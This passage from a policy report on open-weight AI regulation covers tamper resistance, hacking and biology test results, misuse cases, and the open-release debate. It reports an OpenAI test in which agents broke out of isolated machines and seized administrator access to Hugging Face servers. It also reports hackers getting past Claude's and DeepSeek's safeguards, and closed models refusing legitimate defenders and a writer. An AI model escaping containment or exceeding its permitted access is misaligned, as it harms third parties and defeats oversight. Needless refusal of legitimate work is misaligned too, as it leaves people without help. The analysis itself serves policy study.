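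Moonshot AI tried filtering on a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026, the company announced that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) described growing fears of AI-powered attacks at the time. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

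The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next and would have risen by 57.5 without the filtering, so the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. This is probably because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs can use much of the same skill to exploit them, even if it was never trained on guides to cyberattacks. The model was also a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with anything Kimi K3 had learned about hacking.

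This effort would have satisfied a law requiring developers to remove cyberattack material from their training data, yet the published model still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor. If a law instead capped the hacking score at 50 percent, even after an attacker had fine-tuned the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fail without any fine-tuning. To get under the cap, Moonshot might have to make the model much worse at programming, one of the main reasons people use it.

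A requirement for durable safeguards could therefore affect some fields very differently from others. In biology, where the most dangerous knowledge may come from a fairly small set of documents, a developer might meet the requirement by filtering training data. In hacking, it could come close to a ban on open models that are good at programming. Kimi's result is only one case, and a more thorough filter might do better, but Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity.

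### Certifying tamper resistance

A regulator that required tamper resistance would need an agreed way to test it. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure, and they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. Two recent toolkits can run a range of attacks, but neither covers everything an attacker might try, and small changes in an attack's settings can change the result.

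Testers have no settled unit for measuring how much training a safeguard can resist. "Resists 500 steps" could mean 8,000 training examples if each step uses 16, or 32,000 if each uses 64. Testers could also count the tokens, computing power or effort an attacker needs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that developers should specify the attacker before testing, including technical skill, knowledge of the subject, money and time. A certificate could then be limited to a claim such as that a novice with $10,000 and six months could not raise the model's biology score above a stated level.

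Such a claim would still depend on the testers' ingenuity. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. When an attack on a safeguard fails, the testers may only have missed a better method. Regulators could leave a margin for error and repeat the tests as methods improve, but a bad result after publication would come too late to keep the weights private.

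A regulator could also check how the developer trained the model, but this is difficult at present because companies rarely disclose their filtering. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big AI companies could certainly afford such filtering but were "incredibly secretive" about whether they did it. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove it had followed a particular training process without revealing the details. Such a proof could show that Moonshot had removed the cyberattack material, but the regulator would still have to test the finished model to learn how much hacking ability remained.

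## Evidence of misuse in hacking, biology and sexual imagery

Governments and researchers have tested several open-weight models for dangerous abilities, and investigators have published a growing number of cases in which criminals and spies used AI. The evidence of harm is much stronger in some fields than in others. A case for presuming that open release is high risk also needs evidence that openness contributed to the harm, which is harder to find.

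### Hacking tests on Kimi K3

Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

The ExploitBench test measured how far the model got towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the victim's computer. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

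The testers also had Kimi K3 attempt the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven.

One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of working, ten attempts would give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers deliberately left open. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once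 someone had given it a way in.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability, so those models' scores overstate what an ordinary customer could get from them. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only some of their usual tests, and they based the model's overall rating on ExploitBench alone.

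Kimi K3.1 Pro did better in AISI's December tests, which used new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi took over a small company network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for the closed model Claude Mythos 5. This difference could easily be chance. Neither model succeeded on the hardest network, which two closed OpenAI models had already compromised. Each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42. The tests again had no human defenders, and AISI cautioned that the results did not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

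### Attacks that used closed models

Many of the best-documented attacks relied on closed models. In one campaign that Anthropic disclosed, its model Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions, according to Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* describes a hacker who got past Claude's initial resistance and turned to ChatGPT when Claude was not enough.

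Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. A single French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records from a company that provides software for political campaigns, and some of the records revealed people's political opinions. The attackers used Anthropic's ordinary commercial models, and the company found no hacking that used its most capable models.

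These cases show that a developer can lose control of a model without publishing it. For a month, the activist used stolen API keys, which identify paying customers to an AI service, so the requests seemed to come from legitimate users. But once Anthropic looked, it could see the activity, ban accounts, improve its safeguards and warn other companies.

Two of the report's cases about conventional weapons show the limits of banning accounts most clearly. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. A military researcher in China used Claude while designing software for suppressing air defences, and also ran another model on an internal network. Anthropic does not name that model, but it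 was presumably open-weight, and banning the researcher's Claude account would not have affected it.

### Attacks that used open-weight models

Attackers have used open models too, sometimes alongside closed ones. The security company CrowdStrike examined four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises reporting by the magazine WIRED, describes groups that relied mainly on Claude but also used DeepSeek models. One of them broke into at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. All four groups got past the models' safeguards. They exploited no new software flaws, and CrowdStrike thought ordinary security measures could have prevented the break-ins.

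*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes another case, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker used DeepSeek in attacks on organisations in Asia. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malicious software. The timing suggests that AI helped, although the groups may also have had more staff or new orders.

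Attackers can use an open-weight model online without downloading it. DeepSeek also sells access to its models online, and one of CrowdStrike's groups used "DeepSeek Chat", a name DeepSeek gives to its online service. VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025* reports that malware called LAMEHUG sent queries to a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on Hugging Face, and links this use to Fancy Bear, a Russian state hacking group. In both cases a company was processing the attackers' requests and could have refused them. The group that used DeepSeek's online service could have done the same thing if DeepSeek had sold access without publishing any weights.

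The criminal market also depends on hosted models. The security company ThreatDown (2026) traced the suppliers behind websites that sell AI services to criminals. Many of these services were legitimate models under another name, including models from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Models that criminals had trained from scratch were extremely rare. Because these sellers can use open or closed models, a rule that covered only the publication of weights would leave much of their supply intact.

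### Gaps in the record of attacks

By 17 November 2026, the public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers had used AI or credibly seemed to have. Of these, 80 were from 2025 and 177 from 2026. In 79 of the 2026 cases, AI reportedly carried out some of the attack itself. The database grades the evidence for each case and rates only about half as confirmed. Nobody has named the model used in 170 of the 289 cases, so the share of attacks that used open weights is unknown.

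The named cases probably overrepresent closed models. A company that runs a closed model can search its own records for misuse and publish what it finds, as Anthropic did. Investigators can also find records on attackers' computers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* uses many prompt logs left there by programs such as Claude Code. Attackers who run downloaded weights may leave fewer traces. CrowdStrike could study its four groups only because the groups had left their servers open to the public. The small number of known cases involving downloaded models is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

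Past cases are also a poor guide because open models have caught up with the closed ones that attackers were using. The group that attacked Argentine health care used Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched that model in AISI's 32-step attack. If Anthropic had banned the group that summer, it could have switched to a model of similar ability that nobody could cut off. Price may also matter, because open models are often much cheaper to run. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that the main barrier to larger campaigns was now how much AI processing attackers could pay for, rather than the engineering.

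On this evidence, a presumption of high risk that applied only to open release would suit the hacking problem so far poorly, because it would leave out the models that attackers are known to have used most. A better approach would be to test every highly capable model and then ask what publishing its weights would add. Publishing Kimi K3's weights would have given attackers a permanent copy of a model that could sometimes take over a weak network, but closed models could already do so more reliably. Officials reached that result within a week of the model's launch, before the planned release of its weights, so a first check need not take months.

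### Answering biology questions and doing laboratory work

No one has publicly documented a mass-casualty biological attack in which an AI model played an important part. The evidence comes from tests, and the results depend heavily on whether participants answer questions or carry out experiments.

AI models do very well on biology questions. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, OpenAI's closed model o3 answered about 44 percent correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions matched to their specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. The models often did better alone than when novices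 used them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the most out of them.

Laboratory work requires other skills, because someone who knows the right procedure can still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. The tasks, which ran between June and August 2025, together stood in for the main steps of producing a virus.

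Only nine of the 153 people completed the core set of tasks. The success rate was 5.2 percent in the AI group and 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference well within what chance could produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, at which 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant, though people with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they failed to finish.

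The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on the main result. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 percent to about 22 percent. If AI had doubled the rate, the trial would have had nearly a three in four chance of missing the effect. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks. It is also compatible with AI making rare successes somewhat more common, which could matter if one of them led to a pandemic.

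The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from a model's advice. Anthropic reports that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It describes its newer models, released after the trial ended, as more capable.

The trial did not compare open models with closed ones, so its relevance to open release depends on how quickly open models match the models it used. If the lag is a few months, many open models of late 2026 would be more capable than those models. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) found that this earlier open-weight Moonshot model had dual-use abilities similar to those of the closed models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological and other weapons.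 These findings cover what the model knew and would discuss, and the evaluation did not include a laboratory trial.

Unlike a chatbot, the open biology model Evo 2 generates and analyses genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) found that further training restored some of the missing ability to predict human viruses, although the model did only slightly better than chance on a more practical task. Evo 2's developers trained its largest version, which has 40 billion parameters, on about 9.3 trillion units of genetic code. By the usual estimate, this took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

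A presumption of high risk is easier to defend in biology than in hacking, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic and developers could not correct the mistake in a later release. But regulators would have to decide what evidence could overturn the presumption. Question-based tests are quick but seem to overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. Laboratory trials are more realistic, but Hong and colleagues published theirs about six months after the experiments finished, when newer models were already available. A workable rule would probably use question-based tests to clear weak models and reserve laboratory trials for models that match or beat experts on those tests. It would also need a separate test for specialised biology models, which a general compute threshold may miss.

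### Sexual imagery from small, downloadable models

AI-generated sexual imagery has already caused harm many times. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It placed 65 percent of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law. The IWF counts only what its analysts find, so part of the increase may come from where they looked, but that could hardly explain a rise this large. Some of the material shows real children, including past victims of abuse.

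Open release clearly contributed to the production of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. The IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) found that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then produce images offline, where nobody could detect them. A closed service could have checked their requests, whereas Stable Diffusion's filter was easy to remove.

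*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for producing images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96 percent depicted women, and many of the descriptions signalled that the models were intended for making sexual images. The subjects ranged from celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers counted models and downloads, not images, so the number of victims is unknown.

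Closed services can also cause this harm on a very large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI had connected Grok's closed image tool to a large social network, and the case shows that a careless closed service can spread abuse faster than downloadable weights. xAI restricted the tool after a public outcry. No one can restrict downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion in this way, so abuse of open weights is harder to stop.

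Laws that target the most capable models will miss the ones misused to make sexual imagery. Stable Diffusion's developers reported that training its first version took about 150,000 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s. If every processor had run at its maximum speed in the relevant format, about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, training would have taken about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a sixtieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Real training runs are slower, and at a third of the maximum speed the total would fall below the 10^23 operations that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

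A presumption based on openness would cover such models, which is the best argument for preferring it to a capability threshold. The presumption would have mattered most in 2022, before anyone published a capable image model. Now a new model adds to the harm mainly if it does something the old ones can't, such as making convincing video or running on a much cheaper device. The presumption would also burden developers of image models that people use for advertising, games and art, and it would do little about the thousands of people who modify models that are already public.

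A narrower law could still help by requiring developers to check their data for images of child sexual abuse and remove them before training, whether or not they intend to publish the weights. Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, found more than 1,000 verified images of this kind through links in LAION-5B, the public dataset from which Stable Diffusion's developers drew training images.

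### Laws aimed at tools, images and distribution

Several governments have regulated the abuse more directly. The UK had already made it illegal to make or possess AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Its Crime and Policing Bill introduced a further offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program or file made or adapted to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers a derivative model that someone has trained for abuse but not a general image model. It therefore distinguishes models by purpose, which neither a compute threshold nor a presumption based on openness can do.

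Making sexual images of children is a crime, so a company risked prosecution if it tested whether its own model would produce them. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations carry out such tests. Without a legal exception like this, a rebuttable presumption would be unfair to makers of image models, because they would have to prove that a release was safe but could not lawfully gather the evidence.

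The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act applies regardless of which model made the image, so investigators don't have to identify the model. But the Act does not stop anyone from making images in private, and a victim may learn of an image only after classmates or colleagues have copied it.

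The EU's new prohibition on AI systems that generate this material applies earlier, to the product. It is easier to enforce against a "nudifying" app built on open weights than against a person with the same weights at home. Hosting sites can also restrict access. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from its payment processors. The ban did not affect copies already downloaded, but it made new models harder to find for people who don't know how to make their own.

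All these measures work better against sharing and selling than against someone who makes images and keeps them private. A presumption against open release would not stop that person either if they already have the weights. For image models, the evidence supports prohibiting purpose-built tools, removing them from hosting sites and requiring clean training data. It gives much less support to treating all new open weights as high risk.

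## The safety arguments for open release

Supporters of open release think that publishing a model's weights often prevents more harm than it enables. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations argued in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that openness gives defenders tools they control and lets outside researchers examine the models. They added that it stops any one provider from becoming a point of failure and keeps a few companies from holding all the power. The best evidence on the first claim, about defenders, comes from an attack earlier that month on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models.

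### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI (2026) made them less likely to refuse and left out the filters it applies to customers' requests. The models worked on isolated computers whose only connection to the outside world was an internal service for installing software.

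OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the test went wrong. The test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents, copies of a model working on their own, got stuck on these tasks and began looking for the answers elsewhere. They reached the internet through the software service and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. By 12 July, without any person directing them, the agents had gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part.

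Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to work out which of the agents' actions had worked and which credentials the agents had touched. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log of the attack had more than 17,000 events. Most of the agents' actions had failed.

The investigators first tried closed models through commercial services. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which could not tell an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models that carried out the attack came from a different company.

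Staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware to reconstruct the sequence of events and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The log also contained stolen credentials, and none of that data left the company's systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. The agents had obtained some private data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site. SANS, a security training organisation, published an account by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the attack. Lee writes that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because staff could not tell leftover test code from malware.

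### What the case supports

The attack shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defence in an emergency, and that defenders can use an open model instead. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using that model.

Some accounts give GLM-5.2 too much credit, though. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also used the model to detect the attack, but Hugging Face's own account mentions it only for the later analysis. The case also doesn't show that GLM-5.2 did the work better than the closed models would have without their refusals.

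GLM-5.2 didn't refuse, and it ran on Hugging Face's own machines. Only the second advantage required open weights, because a closed provider can also relax its safeguards for customers it has vetted. OpenAI has a programme for this and let Hugging Face join it after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, but it would have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company whose models were carrying out the attack.

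The lack of refusals also helps attackers. In late June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a model they could run themselves. An AI company can do this fairly easily, but a small hospital may have neither the hardware nor the staff.

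The attacking models were closed, but the case suggests what any capable model can do once its safeguards are off. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expects open-weight models to be capable of similar attacks before long. OpenAI makes a similar forecast about their abilities. The case is therefore a reason to be careful with any model this capable, open or closed.

The length of the delay a rule would have imposed on GLM-5.2 also matters. Z.ai released the model in mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face needed it. A three-month delay for testing would have left Hugging Face with an older open model, which might or might not have been good enough. A two-week delay would have made no difference. Z.ai chose a delay of that length for GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).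 Regulators considering a delay should take into account the attacks that defenders would handle worse in the meantime.

### Examination by outside researchers

A researcher who uses a closed model through an API sees its answers but not the calculations behind them, and has to follow the provider's terms. With the weights, the researcher can study those calculations, retrain the model, and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. For example, Tamirisa and colleagues could develop TAR, their tamper-resistance method, on Llama 3 because Meta had published its weights.

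The letter's signatories compare this with open-source software, where many people can read the code and report flaws. The comparison is only partly right. A programmer can often find a bug by reading source code and then fix it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Researchers have to find most of a model's flaws by experiment, and a fix does not reach the copies that attackers already have.

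Outsiders can examine closed models too, but only with the developer's permission. After the Hugging Face attack, two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, studying a model that nobody outside the company could download. They examined how the agents had behaved and coordinated, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI redacted some information, but the investigators say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

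How much research a restriction would prevent depends on which models it covers. The Llama model in the TAR experiments was too small to fall under a rule for the most capable models. But a model that small could hardly have carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so researchers who want to understand that kind of behaviour need access to much more capable models, which would also be the most dangerous to publish. Giving the weights only to vetted researchers would preserve part of the benefit but exclude people the developer or regulator had not thought to invite.

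### Dependence on a single provider

If a closed service stops, everyone who relies on it loses it at once, as happened in June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for every customer. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. A security team that depended on Mythos 5 would have been without it for more than two weeks, while downloaded weights would have kept working.

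The order also shows why a government might want a provider to be able to turn a model off, even though that control makes the provider a point of failure for its customers. Forlini notes that officials acted after receiving reports of a way around Fable's safeguards on hacking. If the flaw had been as dangerous as they feared, turning the model off would have protected the public, and nobody could have done that if the weights had been published.

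Even without open weights, customers can reduce their dependence on a single provider by keeping accounts with two closed ones, though a broad enough government order could cut off both. Open models also have shared weaknesses. Thousands of derivatives may inherit a flaw from one popular original, and a large share of the world's open models is distributed through Hugging Face. If the agents had altered the files there, many people could have downloaded compromised models before anyone noticed.

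### Power over AI

If only a few companies have capable models, those companies and the governments that can give them orders decide who may use the models and for what. A company could use this power to weaken its rivals, or a government could use it against its critics. Open weights should make such abuses harder because other people can keep a copy of the model and adapt it.

The evidence for this is indirect. Many people have modified open models, and those models are not far behind the best closed ones, so many people clearly have access to capable AI. It is harder to tell whether that access has made anyone less able to abuse power.

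Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries most about a different kind of concentration. In a reply to the letter, which Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Publishing weights does little about this danger, because the government could train its best model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Open release helps others match the best model of a few months ago, but whoever has the best private model keeps the lead.

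Open release also leaves users dependent on the few companies that can afford to train large models and choose to publish them. Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, said in November 2025 that the company needed to be open "right now" for people to use its models. Uren reports that the Chinese government was considering export controls on open-weight models. If these companies stopped publishing, users would keep the models they had but get no new ones.

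The signatories also argue that open weights strengthen competition. Competition helps safety if customers can leave a careless provider, but it can also push companies to release models before testing them properly.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The signatories of the letter included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. When they wrote it, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need comparable models when attackers use advanced AI. They also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would rule out almost any presumption of high risk before harm occurs. Waiting for demonstrated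 harm may be reasonable for email fraud, but it is a poor rule for a harm that could be catastrophic the first time.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In his main example, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He argued that defending against it would take years even in the best case, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

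The Hugging Face case doesn't answer this objection, because the company could close the flaws and rebuild its servers soon after it understood the attack. If an open model designed a vaccine just as quickly, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients. The argument about defenders is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology. However, Amodei's biological scenario is still a forecast, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 models did not significantly help novices complete the main laboratory tasks.

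Even in hacking, defenders can sometimes benefit more from restricted access. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave selected defenders a head start in finding flaws. If the company had published the weights in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time. But a company has to choose the defenders in advance, and it may leave out the next victim. Hugging Face, for example, was not in OpenAI's programme when it was attacked.

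Amodei wants mandatory safety tests instead of a ban. The tests would cover capable models, whether open or closed, but exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation. He thinks China may cooperate on biological weapons because preventing them is in its interest too.

Neither Amodei nor the signatories would presume that open release is high risk. They disagree about whether the developer of a very capable model should have to produce evidence before publishing it. Because a release cannot be undone, Amodei has the better case for models that might help cause a pandemic. His proposed exemption for the thousands of weaker models would leave their developers as free as the signatories want.

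### Restriction by other means

Some critics think that the closed developers want to restrict open models, whatever they say in public. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, accused closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate open competition. He made the accusation a week before Amodei's reply. Uren also cites an anonymous source, whom Axios described as close to the administration, who said that leading labs or their allies lobbied for a ban every three to five months. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated one.

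A developer could oppose a ban and still support measures that reduce open release. Amodei wants to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. He also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on large numbers of answers from another developer's model. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, so both measures could slow open release without restricting it directly. Amodei says he is worried about the Chinese state, and that it matters far less whether the models are open. The signatories defend distillation as a common technique but accept targeted action against unlawful copying.

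It is uncertain how much a crackdown on distillation would achieve. Uren cites Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and Nathan Lambert, who thinks people overstate distillation's effect. If they are right, stopping it would slow Chinese open models less than Amodei hopes and his critics fear.

Mandatory tests could also restrict open release, depending on what a model must do to pass. A developer of a closed model can point to safeguards and monitoring that it controls. The same test would be much harder for the developer of an open model to pass if it had to show equally reliable safeguards on copies it does not control. Amodei's reply does not specify the standard, so the critics cannot be sure that testing would be neutral between open and closed models.

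Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and lose customers to cheaper open ones. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware for running open models, Microsoft rents out computers, and Meta and Mistral AI have built much of their reputation in AI on publishing weights. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing open models, praised them for letting staff work "without asking anyone's permission". These interests are a reason to give more weight to observers who sell neither kind of model, though they don't show that anyone is wrong.

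In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) complains that Claude Fable 5 would not even proofread his article about the attack and switched him to a less capable model. Chinese open models seemed to have no such restrictions, and he thought users could probably remove any that did exist. He sees a risk that limits meant to make people safer are making them less safe.

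This is a good criticism of how closed developers treated defenders in July 2026. Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers whose models had refused. If providers vetted more defenders in advance and answered urgent requests quickly, fewer defenders would need an open model to get around a refusal. They would still have reason to want an open model for working with logs that contain passwords, and in case their provider shuts off access.

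## Safeguards that providers of open weights cannot technically deliver

A safety rule can be worded the same for open and closed models and still be impossible for anyone who publishes weights to follow, because it assumes that the provider controls the model after release. Suppose the Lisbon company runs Tejo as an online service and also publishes the weights. It can switch off the service within minutes, but it can't switch off a copy on a stranger's laptop, and it doesn't know that the copy exists. The company therefore can't obey a law that requires it to be able to shut Tejo down unless the law covers only the service.

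### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes involving the largest AI models. In its final form, the bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Tejo's training took about a sixteenth of that many operations. The bill also concerned very large harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure.

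Under the first version, a developer had to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. It had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes people might make to the model after training. Until the developer could rule out the danger, it had to be able to shut the model down fully and promptly.

Both duties were a serious problem for open release. The bill did not yet define a full shutdown, so the requirement might have covered copies on other people's computers. And since enough fine-tuning can undo any known safeguard, the developer of a capable open model could hardly rule out that someone would make it dangerous.

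The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that a "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on models that might later stop working. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued against regulating the model rather than its uses. He compared a model to an electric motor, which one customer may build into a dialysis machine and another into a guided bomb. The comparison is weaker for a model that could do much of the bomb-maker's work.

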